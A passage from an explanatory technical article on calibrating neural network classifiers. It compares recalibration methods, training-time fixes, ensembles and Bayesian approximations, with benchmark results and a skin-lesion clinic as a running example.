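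| Model | Accuracy | Average agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points |

The largest model was right more often than the smallest, but it also repeated its answers more often, including the wrong ones. Across all three families, moving to a larger model improved calibration in 8 comparisons and worsened it in 7.

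Byun and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE of the stated confidence averaged 0.243 on questions with a fixed set of answers and 0.419 on open questions. Changing the prompt, for instance by asking the model to reason first, did not consistently improve the results. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

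### Language models before and after preference training

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it acts as an ordinary classifier, and its softmax assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), base models, which have only learned to predict the next word of existing text, are reasonably well calibrated on such questions. Later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, makes calibration worse even when it improves accuracy.

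The log-loss account probably explains why base models are well calibrated. Like the image networks of 2017, they learn by lowering a log loss, but they train on so much text that they cannot memorise most of it. Their training accuracy is therefore close to their accuracy on new text, and because log loss is a proper scoring rule, lowering it favours probabilities that match that accuracy. Preference training rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. That reward is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can score well even if the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are not correct 70% of the time.

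Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to two further causes. Models trained to follow instructions are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user proposes it. Most benchmarks also give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so developers who choose models by benchmark score favor those that guess confidently.

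It is hard to say how much preference training harms calibration in current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's position paper reports no new measurements. Its evidence for the harm comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which compared calibration before and after that training. They looked through the public reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change better than its size, and newer training methods may have altered both.

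Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in instruction-tuned models, confidence stated in words is sometimes better calibrated than the softmax scores. Users of a chat service usually see only the text, so the stated confidence is what matters to them.

### Which networks err in which direction

Image classifiers tend to be overconfident when they are trained on ordinary labels until they fit nearly all of their training set. This overconfidence was severe in the networks of 2017 but only slight in the first vision transformers. Classifiers trained with softened labels, and recent ImageNet networks such as ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, tend to be underconfident on ordinary images. Language and vision-language models are mostly overconfident after preference training, though o3 is a partial exception. Almost all of these models shift towards overconfidence when the test data differ from the training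 data.

Neither the size of a network nor its year of publication reliably predicts whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and fine-tuning on a new task can change which it is. A clinic that adopts a pretrained network therefore has to check on its own held-out images, after the last round of training. If the clinic assumes the network is overconfident, like those studied in 2017, and lowers every score when the network is actually underconfident, it makes the calibration worse and sends its physicians more needless warnings.

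## How does post-hoc recalibration work, and which method works best?

Temperature scaling is the simplest form of post-hoc recalibration and the most widely used. It has four steps, in which T is the one fitted number, called the temperature:

1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Run it on the held-out examples and record the logits and the true classes.
3. Find the T above zero that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples.
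4. Divide all later logits by T before applying the softmax.

In the earlier softmax example, dividing the logits of 4, 2 and 0 by a T of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.867 to 0.665. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and accuracy stay the same. As T grows, the confidence approaches 1 divided by the number of classes, and as T shrinks towards zero, it approaches 1.

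Guo and colleagues found the best T in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. The method doesn't need the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. They trace the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used such a factor to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

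### What the best temperature guarantees

Write β for 1/T, z_k for the logit of class k, and y for the true class. The log loss on one example is

log(sum over k of exp(βz_k)) − βz_y.

Let p_k be the rescaled probability of class k. The slope of the loss with respect to β is then

(sum over k of p_k z_k) − z_y.

At the lowest point the slope averages zero over the held-out examples, so

average of z_y = average of (sum over k of p_k z_k).

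The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the rescaled probabilities were correct. For an overconfident network, the right side is larger at T = 1 because the softmax puts nearly all the probability on the highest logit, while the true class often has a lower one. Raising T moves probability to the lower logits, which reduces the right side until the two sides are equal.

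The search is easy because the slope of the loss always increases with β, so there are no false minima. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best T if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. They also show that T is best when the log loss observed on the held-out data equals the average log loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct.

In a simple case, meeting this condition makes confidence match accuracy. The two-class network constructed in the discussion of log loss has 80% accuracy on new examples and the same margin on each. If its logits are 4 and 0, the left side of the condition is 0.8 × 4 and the right side is the confidence times 4. The confidence must therefore be 0.8, which requires a T of about 2.9.

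When the margins differ, the condition guarantees less. Suppose that half of a network's predictions have a margin of 2 and are right 60% of the time, and the other half have a margin of 6 and are right 90% of the time (again a constructed example):

| Temperature | Confidence at margin 2 (60% correct) | Confidence at margin 6 (90% correct) | Average confidence (75% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
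| 3.0 (lowest log loss) | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 3.4 (average confidence equals accuracy) | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The best temperature removes most of the error, but it leaves one half overconfident by 6 points and the other underconfident by 2. Log loss is minimised when the gaps, each multiplied by its margin, cancel out, and they do here because 2 × 0.06 equals 6 × 0.02. Choosing the temperature this way therefore does not make average confidence equal accuracy, let alone calibrate every score.

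The last row of the table uses a rule from *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023), which sets T so that average confidence on the held-out data equals accuracy. Clarté and colleagues compared the two rules on eight combinations of image network and dataset. The temperatures were close (1.42 and 1.43 for one ResNet on CIFAR-10), and the ECEs never differed by more than half a percentage point, so the choice of rule matters little in practice. A more serious limitation is that no single T can calibrate both halves of the constructed network.

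Both rules break down if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out data. The log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every score rises to 1. A classifier can easily make no mistakes by chance when the held-out set is small. With 97% accuracy, it gets all 50 images in a set right about 22% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies, forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a mild penalty to the fit. The penalty seems better for recent image classifiers, because underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt need a temperature below 1.

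### Maps with more freedom

In a two-class problem, temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot correct a classifier that favours one class. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, can, because it replaces the logit z with az + b. Suppose engineers train a calibrated classifier on equal numbers of melanomas and moles, and a clinic then uses it where only one lesion in ten is a melanoma. If each kind of lesion looks the same in both places, the right correction is to lower every melanoma logit by log 9, or about 2.2, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.1. Platt scaling needs little held-out data because it fits only two numbers, and every example helps to determine both.

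Temperature and Platt scaling both assume that a smooth curve of a particular shape relates scores to accuracy. Histogram binning makes no such assumption. It sorts the held-out predictions into bins by score and replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin. This can correct any pattern, including overconfidence around 0.6 and underconfidence around 0.9. But each new score is estimated only from the examples in its bin. With 50 predictions in a bin and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the new score is nearly 6 percentage points.

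Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it chooses the steps from the data so that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. For example, suppose five held-out predictions have scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the first and third are wrong. The second is right but the third, which has a higher score, is wrong, so the method pools them at 0.5. The new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Thousands of examples give more sensible steps, but the lowest and highest can still be exactly 0 or 1, and the log loss becomes infinite if an outcome contradicts such a score.

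With more than two classes, engineers usually apply these methods to each class separately ("melanoma or not", "mole or not") and then rescale the results to sum to one. Vector and matrix scaling instead fit all the classes together. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and shift, so it can correct a network that is overconfident about melanomas but not about warts. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a shift, so it can lower the melanoma logit specifically when the mole logit is also high.

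This freedom increases the number of values to fit, and with it the need for data:

| Method | Fitted numbers for K classes | 3 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 6 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 12 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Vector and matrix scaling can also change the predicted class, and therefore the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

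Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but can change the result of vector or matrix scaling, as *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* explains. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10. If vector scaling halves the second logit and leaves the first alone, the confidence is 0.88 for the first pair and 0.999 for the second. Using log probabilities instead of raw logits avoids this problem.

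### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on networks for images and text. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they fitted each map on 5,000 held-out images and tested it on another 10,000:

| Method | ECE | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
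| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed more than nine tenths of the ECE, while matrix scaling, which includes temperature scaling as a special case, increased it. Matrix scaling overfitted because it had 10,100 numbers to fit and only about 50 held-out images per class, so it could fit accidental patterns in those images. Larger logits on the images it had fitted then reduced the log loss further, as happens when a large network memorises its training set. On CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling has only 110 numbers to fit, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.6% to 1.0%, close to the 0.83% of temperature scaling. On ImageNet it would have needed a million numbers, and the fit did not converge.

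The multipliers fitted by vector scaling were nearly the same for all classes, so its results were almost identical to those of temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". Their results support this for the networks they tested, most of which shared the same fault, inflated logits. Histogram binning still had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on photographs of cars (1.74% against 2.35%), and isotonic regression did slightly better on film reviews. But temperature scaling took little compute and rarely did badly, and it became the default.

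### Flexibility that depends on the amount of data

There are theoretical reasons to use more than one parameter. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) analyse a plain logistic regression on two classes whose features follow normal distributions with different variances. Even in this simple setting, the exact correction contains the square of the logit, which temperature and Platt scaling both lack. For two classes, they therefore propose quadratic scaling, which replaces the logit z with az² + bz + c.

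With many classes, a full quadratic map would have far too many parameters, so they returned to matrix scaling and tried to stop it from overfitting. Structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling, which brings the logits of different networks to a common scale. It then fits a matrix and a set of shifts, with a penalty on every departure from the temperature-scaled result. The class multipliers, the shifts and the terms that link different classes each have a separate penalty, with a weight of

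λ × (number of parameters in the group)^ρ / (number of held-out examples)^τ,

where λ, ρ and τ are constants fixed in advance. If ρ and τ are both 1, doubling the held-out set halves every penalty. With 100 classes and the same λ throughout, the penalty weight on the 9,900 terms that link classes is also 99 times that on the 100 shifts. A small held-out set therefore gives something close to temperature scaling, and a large one allows the map to use the whole matrix.

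### CalArena

CalArena, the largest comparison so far, tested about 20 methods in what Berta and colleagues describe as nearly 2,000 experiments, though their list adds up to 1,791. In each experiment, they took one model's predictions on one dataset, fitted every recalibration method on the validation part and scored it on the test part. Most of the data are tabular (rows of numbers and categories, such as patient records), and only 41 experiments use images.

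The benchmark's main ranking is based on how much each method lowers the Brier score. A method's win rate in an experiment is the share of competitors it beats, and the benchmark averages these rates across experiments. The competitors include the original model before recalibration, so a method with a lower win rate than that model has probably done more harm than good.

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration (a related three-parameter curve) had the highest average win rates on problems with two classes. All three are logistic methods, which transform the logits or log-probabilities smoothly and convert the result back to a probability with the sigmoid. A smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty on sharp bends, came fourth.

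The widely used scikit-learn library applies Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits, which squeezes together scores such as 0.99 and 0.999. On the two-class image tasks, this version lowered the Brier score by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.034 for the version that uses logits.

For more than two classes, structured matrix scaling came first, followed by its vector version and ordinary vector scaling. Win rates say nothing about the size of the gains, which varied enormously. The table gives the average fall in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, with negative numbers for harm:

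| Method | Classical tabular models (520 experiments) | Advanced tabular models (84) | Image networks (20) | ImageNet networks (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | too slow |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |
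| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | too slow |

Recalibration barely helped the advanced tabular models or the classical ones. In the 832 two-class experiments with classical tabular models, the best win rate was about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 without recalibration. Recalibration clearly helped image networks. In the 20 multiclass experiments on these networks, the win rate was below 0.2 without recalibration and nearly 0.95 with structured matrix scaling.

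Structured and ordinary matrix scaling fit the same number of parameters, so the difference between 5.17 and −10.12 comes from the penalties. Dirichlet calibration, an earlier method with simpler penalties, barely improved the image networks (0.06). General-purpose machine learning also did poorly. Boosted decision trees were competitive on only a few of the benchmarks, though they improved when Berta and colleagues made them smaller and forced them to preserve the order of the scores.

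With 1,000 classes, the matrix is too large to fit in a reasonable time. The best method on ImageNet was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the rescaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. It lowered the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for plain temperature scaling.

The evidence for structured matrix scaling is good but not quite independent, because the researchers who designed it also designed quadratic scaling and built CalArena. They have published the data and code, so others can check the ranking. They ran every method with fixed settings, which may disadvantage some competitors, and included no language models.

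The ranking may overstate the benefit of structured matrix scaling for a warning system, which usually needs only the top score. In the 20 image experiments, structured matrix scaling lowered the top-class ECE by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for temperature scaling. Its extra parameters therefore mostly improve the probabilities of the other classes and slightly raise accuracy (by 0.8 points).

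The skin classifier's engineers could reasonably start with temperature scaling and switch to structured matrix scaling if it lowers the Brier score on fresh images. They have few classes and a few thousand held-out images, so trying it carries little risk.

### How binning can lower ECE and still do harm

In CalArena, the smooth methods generally beat the binning methods, but the ranking can reverse under ECE. On the 832 two-class experiments with classical tabular models, histogram binning with equal counts lowered ECE the most, by 2.4 percentage points, but it ranked last by Brier score, behind the models without recalibration.

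The low ECE follows almost directly from the method. After binning, the classifier gives only about ten different scores, each equal to the frequency observed in its bin. New examples from the same bin will have roughly that frequency, so the gap between score and frequency is small. But predictions that used to score 0.91 and 0.99 now share a score, which can raise the refinement error, as merging scores did for the skin classifier. The bin frequencies are also noisy estimates, which adds calibration error.

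With many classes, binning can also make predictions much less accurate. On ImageNet, equal-count binning lowered ECE by 2.8 points and accuracy by 74 points. Most of this follows from how the method bins scores. For each class separately, it puts the tenth of the images with the highest scores into the top bin. Only one image in 1,000 belongs to the class, so at most 1% of the images in that bin can belong to it. A confident score of 0.95 therefore becomes about 0.01, the same as for the many other classes in whose top bin the image also falls, and the classifier can hardly tell these classes apart. ECE falls because confidence and accuracy are both very low, and therefore close to each other.

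Isotonic regression avoids the worst of this because it uses the data to decide where to place its steps, but it still maps some different scores to the same value. A variant that joins the steps with sloping lines did better on the tabular benchmarks and on ImageNet. On the smaller image datasets, it improved the Brier score slightly less on average than the ordinary version did, so smoothness generally helps, but not always.

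### Fixing the problem during training

Engineers who control the training can also try to prevent overconfidence. Label smoothing, described earlier, does this by softening the targets. Focal loss multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class and γ is a constant. With γ = 2, an example that already has a probability of 0.9 counts for only a hundredth of its ordinary loss, so making the logits still larger reduces the loss very little. Both methods lower confidence whether or not it exceeds the network's accuracy, and neither loss is a proper scoring rule.

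In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) link each training example to the ten others that the network represents most similarly, and penalize the network for giving linked examples different probabilities, on the idea that much of this difference is noise. Linking examples at random instead gave a higher log loss in all three of their checks, so the benefit does not come from smoothing alone.

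Since one temperature is so cheap to fit, the useful question is how much of a training method's advantage is left afterwards. Horowitz and Gal measured test log loss before and after temperature scaling in 11 combinations of network and dataset. Three of them are a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and a text network on newsgroup posts:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, before → after | CIFAR-100, before → after | Newsgroups, before → after |
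|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 0.197 → 0.158 | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.813 → 0.731 |
| Focal loss | 0.157 → 0.157 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.785 → 0.707 |
| Label smoothing | 0.184 → 0.183 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.641 → 0.636 |
| Neighborhood smoothing | 0.175 → 0.157 | 0.776 → 0.761 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

On CIFAR-10, focal loss gave much better calibration than ordinary training, but temperature scaling with a single temperature eliminated the difference. On CIFAR-100, about a third of the advantage remained after scaling. Label smoothing gave better calibration than ordinary training on both image datasets before temperature scaling and worse calibration afterwards. Across the CIFAR experiments, the spread in ECE among the eight training methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points afterwards. Much of these methods' calibration benefit thus comes from lowering confidence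 uniformly, which temperature scaling does just as well and can tune to the data.

Neighborhood smoothing kept more of its advantage after temperature scaling in most of the image experiments, so a single temperature evidently does not reproduce everything that a change in training can do. With a ResNet-50, it kept nearly three quarters of its lead over ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets, partly because it also made the network more accurate. It had the lowest log loss after scaling in seven of the eight image and tabular settings, but its gains on tabular and text data were about 1% or less. Label smoothing departed from its usual pattern on the newsgroup posts, where it kept more than half of its lead.

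A fourth approach trains the recalibration map together with the network, on the training data alone. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) trains the map's parameters at a lower learning rate than the rest of the network. The version it recommends adds no parameters and treats the network's last layer as the map. For a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, log loss was 2.98 with ordinary training, 1.78 after temperature scaling and 1.08 with joint training.

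Much of this large gain probably comes from a better classifier, since joint training also raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%. The ordinary network was weak to begin with. The 110-layer ResNet of 2017 had an accuracy of 72% on the same dataset and a log loss of 1.04 after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, where the two networks were about equally accurate, joint training and temperature scaling both reached a log loss of 0.38. Post-hoc matrix scaling reached 0.28, but it again failed to converge on CIFAR-100.

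## Do ensembles and Bayesian approximations help, especially when the data change?

Temperature scaling gives two images with the same logits the same confidence, even if one resembles the training images and the other comes from an unfamiliar camera. Averaging the predictions of several networks can give the two images different confidences. Networks trained on the same data mostly agree on familiar images and differ more often on unfamiliar ones. When they pick different classes, the averaged confidence drops.

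### What averaging does to confidence

In this constructed example, engineers train three versions of the skin classifier to tell melanomas from moles. The table gives the probability of melanoma that each network assigns to three images of melanomas.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Melanoma, 0.95 |
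| Melanoma in poor light | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Melanoma, 0.58 |
| Melanoma resembling a mole | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Mole, 0.95 |

If the clinic issues a warning when confidence is below 0.90, the averaged prediction triggers one for the second image, whereas the first network alone would not have. The third image triggers no warning because all three networks make the same mistake with high confidence. Averaging exposes only errors that the networks do not share. If the training set had no melanomas like the third, even a hundred networks trained on it would probably all predict a mole.

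The averaged confidence cannot exceed the average of the networks' own confidences, because no network gives any class more than its top probability. The two are equal when all the networks choose the same class, as with the first and third images. The averaged confidence is lower when the networks choose different classes, as with the second image, where it is 0.58 and the networks' own confidences average 0.85.

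Averaging the networks' predictions usually also raises accuracy, since their separate mistakes partly cancel. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce overconfidence, but they make an underconfident classifier even more underconfident.

### Three ways to get many predictions

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train the same design several times, starting from different random weights and shuffling the training examples differently each time. Each network minimizes a proper scoring rule such as log loss. An optional step also trains it on slightly perturbed inputs. At prediction time, the system averages the networks' probabilities. The recommended default is five networks, which take five times as much computation to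 train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage.

Older ensemble methods trained each member on a random resample of the training data so that the members would differ. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made the results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data made the members differ enough.

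Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of the network's internal values to zero at each step, and engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Their method leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same image through the network many times with different values set to zero, and averages the resulting probabilities. It needs no more training computation or storage than an ordinary network, but each prediction takes many passes instead of one.

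The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It estimates how far the weights could move before the network fitted the training data noticeably worse. Take a single weight with trained value w*, and let h be the curvature of the total training loss at that point. Near w*,

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²,

so exp(−loss) has the shape of a normal distribution with mean w* and variance 1/h. A steep loss leaves little doubt about the weight, and a flat one leaves a lot.

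For a whole network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, far too large to handle exactly. Engineers therefore approximate it or, more often, apply the method only to the last layer. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that the last-layer version needs no retraining and can be added to any trained network.

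The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so uncertainty in the weights makes the logit uncertain. The logit's variance v is large for images with features that were rare in training. With two classes, averaging the probability over this uncertainty gives nearly the same result as dividing the logit by √(1 + πv/8). If the logit is 4, the ordinary confidence is 0.98. The averaged confidence is between 0.97 and 0.98 with a variance of 0.5, and 0.87 with a variance of 9. The divisor is in effect a temperature that varies by image, here 1.09 for the smaller variance and 2.13 for the larger.

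A last-layer Bayesian approximation can lower confidence on an unfamiliar image only if the earlier layers produce unusual features for it. The approximation treats those layers as certain, so if they turn a strange image into ordinary features, the variance stays small and the confidence stays high.

| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with temperature scaling | 1 run | 1 network | 1 pass |
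| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 runs | 5 networks | 5 passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | 1 network | 1 pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run, then the curvature | 1 network and a matrix | About 1 pass |

### The Bayesian formula and the doubts about it

All three methods can be read as approximations of one formula:

P(class | image, data) = ∫ P(class | image, w) P(w | data) dw.

Here w stands for all the weights of the network. The posterior, P(w | data), measures how plausible a setting of the weights is, given the training data and a prior distribution chosen in advance. The formula averages the predictions of every possible network, weighted by plausibility. Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so practical methods approximate it. A deep ensemble averages equally over a few good solutions, Monte Carlo dropout averages over thinned versions of one solution, and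 Laplace uses a normal distribution around one solution. Variational inference usually learns a separate normal distribution for each weight during training, which doubles the number of parameters.

Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles have consistently outperformed the more explicitly Bayesian methods, and they give an explanation from Fort and colleagues (2020). Separate training runs end in different regions of good weights, with poor weights in between. The other methods usually explore weights near one solution, where the networks are similar and share most of their mistakes.

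There are reasons to doubt this explanation's implication that a better approximation of the formula would give better predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate networks is the true model. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best candidate, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members, which can be better when no single candidate is right. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee good predictions under distribution shift.

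*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) gave a more direct reason for doubt. The researchers carefully sampled networks from the posterior and averaged their predictions, which were systematically worse than those of simpler methods, including a single conventionally trained network. Predictions improved significantly when the researchers sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1. Setting T to 0.1 is like counting the prior and every training example ten times. This temperature acts on the distribution of the weights, whereas temperature scaling acts on the logits. If the correct posterior predicts worse than a deliberately distorted one, it is not clear why engineers should work to approximate it more accurately.

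Later work offers less damaging explanations for these "cold posteriors". *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) showed that each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect on its own. Curation is the careful selection of a dataset's examples, which can make the labels more reliable than the model assumes. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that sharpening helps only if the original posterior underfits, that is, gives too much weight to networks that fit the data poorly. On these accounts, the formula is sound, and the problem is the prior or the assumptions about the labels. But engineers rarely know the right prior for millions of weights, so they must still judge these methods by test results.

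### Why a temperature stops working

Temperature scaling works only if the relation between logits and accuracy is the same in use as on the held-out data. The constructed two-class network from the previous section has a margin of 4 on every image and 80% accuracy, so its best temperature is 2.9, which gives a confidence of 0.80. If a new camera blurred the images, and the margin fell to 3 and the accuracy to 60%, the same temperature would give a confidence of 0.74, which is 14 points too high. The blurred images would need a temperature of 7.4.

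The correction still helps, since the confidence would have been 0.95 without it. But if the clinic uses both cameras, no single temperature suits all its images. Ensembles may have an advantage here, because the networks' predictions may differ more on the blurred images, which would lower the confidence for those images alone.

### The comparison of 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large test of this idea. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels. They also used handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways, and 37 million online advertising records, in which they replaced categories with random new ones at increasing rates.

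The study compared an uncorrected network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks. It also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they apply only to the last layer. Temperature scaling used only clean held-out data. The table gives the ECE across the corrupted test sets, where the upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the sets reached or exceeded.

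| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Dropout in the last layer | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
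| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested | 25.4% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Temperature scaling kept ECE low on clean and slightly corrupted images, but fell behind as the corruption got worse. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was close to the ensemble's at the median and 7 points higher at the upper quartile. It still did better than no correction on both image datasets.

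The methods also differ in Brier score. On ImageNet, the median was 0.733 without correction, 0.726 with temperature scaling and 0.667 with the ensemble. An ensemble can lower refinement error by being a better classifier, whereas temperature scaling cannot change it (see the first section). Dropout had a low ECE but a median Brier score of 0.754, worse than no correction, so its better calibration came with worse predictions.

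The advertisement data are the main exception. Temperature scaling made both ECE and the Brier score worse than no correction, so a correction fitted on old data can do harm. The ensemble had the lowest median Brier score, but its ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's. Dropout had a lower Brier score than the ensemble when more than 60% of the categories were random.

Variational inference did best on the shifted digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on the clean ones. Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on ImageNet and on text. The ranking of methods on digits did not carry over to the other datasets, which is a reason to distrust results from small benchmarks. Ensembles again did best on a text task and a genomics task that included inputs from outside the known classes.

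An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks. The larger networks were no better calibrated than the ordinary ones under medium to severe corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. The comparison did allow ensembles more computation, since it set ten networks against one. It also didn't test an ensemble with a fitted temperature.

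### Pretrained networks

Engineers now usually start from a large pretrained network, which may reduce the benefit of ensembles. The pretrained network may already handle new data better, and ensemble members that share it may be too similar to make different predictions.

The broadest recent test, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), uses real changes in the data rather than artificial corruptions. Its eight tasks include classifying mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, retinal images taken in different places and with different equipment, and wildlife photographs from different locations. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models, some from scratch and some by fine-tuning pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, and then formed ensembles of three models.

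Under shift, ensembles were better calibrated than their members whichever recalibration method the researchers used, and this was also true of fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuned networks were much better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks did best overall. A check on model size indicated that the pretrained networks were better calibrated because of pretraining, not their larger size.

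The members of these ensembles had different architectures or came from different pretrained networks, so their predictions probably differed more than those of five copies of one design would. The results are therefore good evidence for mixing pretrained networks, but weaker evidence for fine-tuning the same one several times.

Sharing the whole pretrained network gives much poorer results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial photographs. They froze each encoder, trained only a final layer to classify its features, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and nearly all the classifiers became heavily overconfident.

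Fitting a temperature on 400 clean images did not reduce ECE at the third level of cloud. For encoders pretrained on images of the Earth, ECE was 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after. For general-purpose encoders, it rose from 24.1% to 25.1%. ECE on clean images was already below 4% before scaling, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1, which would leave the scores almost unchanged.

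Ensembles of five final layers on the same encoder helped only a little. For one encoder, Prithvi, they lowered ECE by 0.9 points at the first cloud level and 2.6 points at the third, but raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth. All five layers receive the same features, so if cloud makes the features of a forest resemble those of a lake, the layers are likely to make the same error. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Bayesian final layer, a Gaussian process. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but raised it on clean images from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

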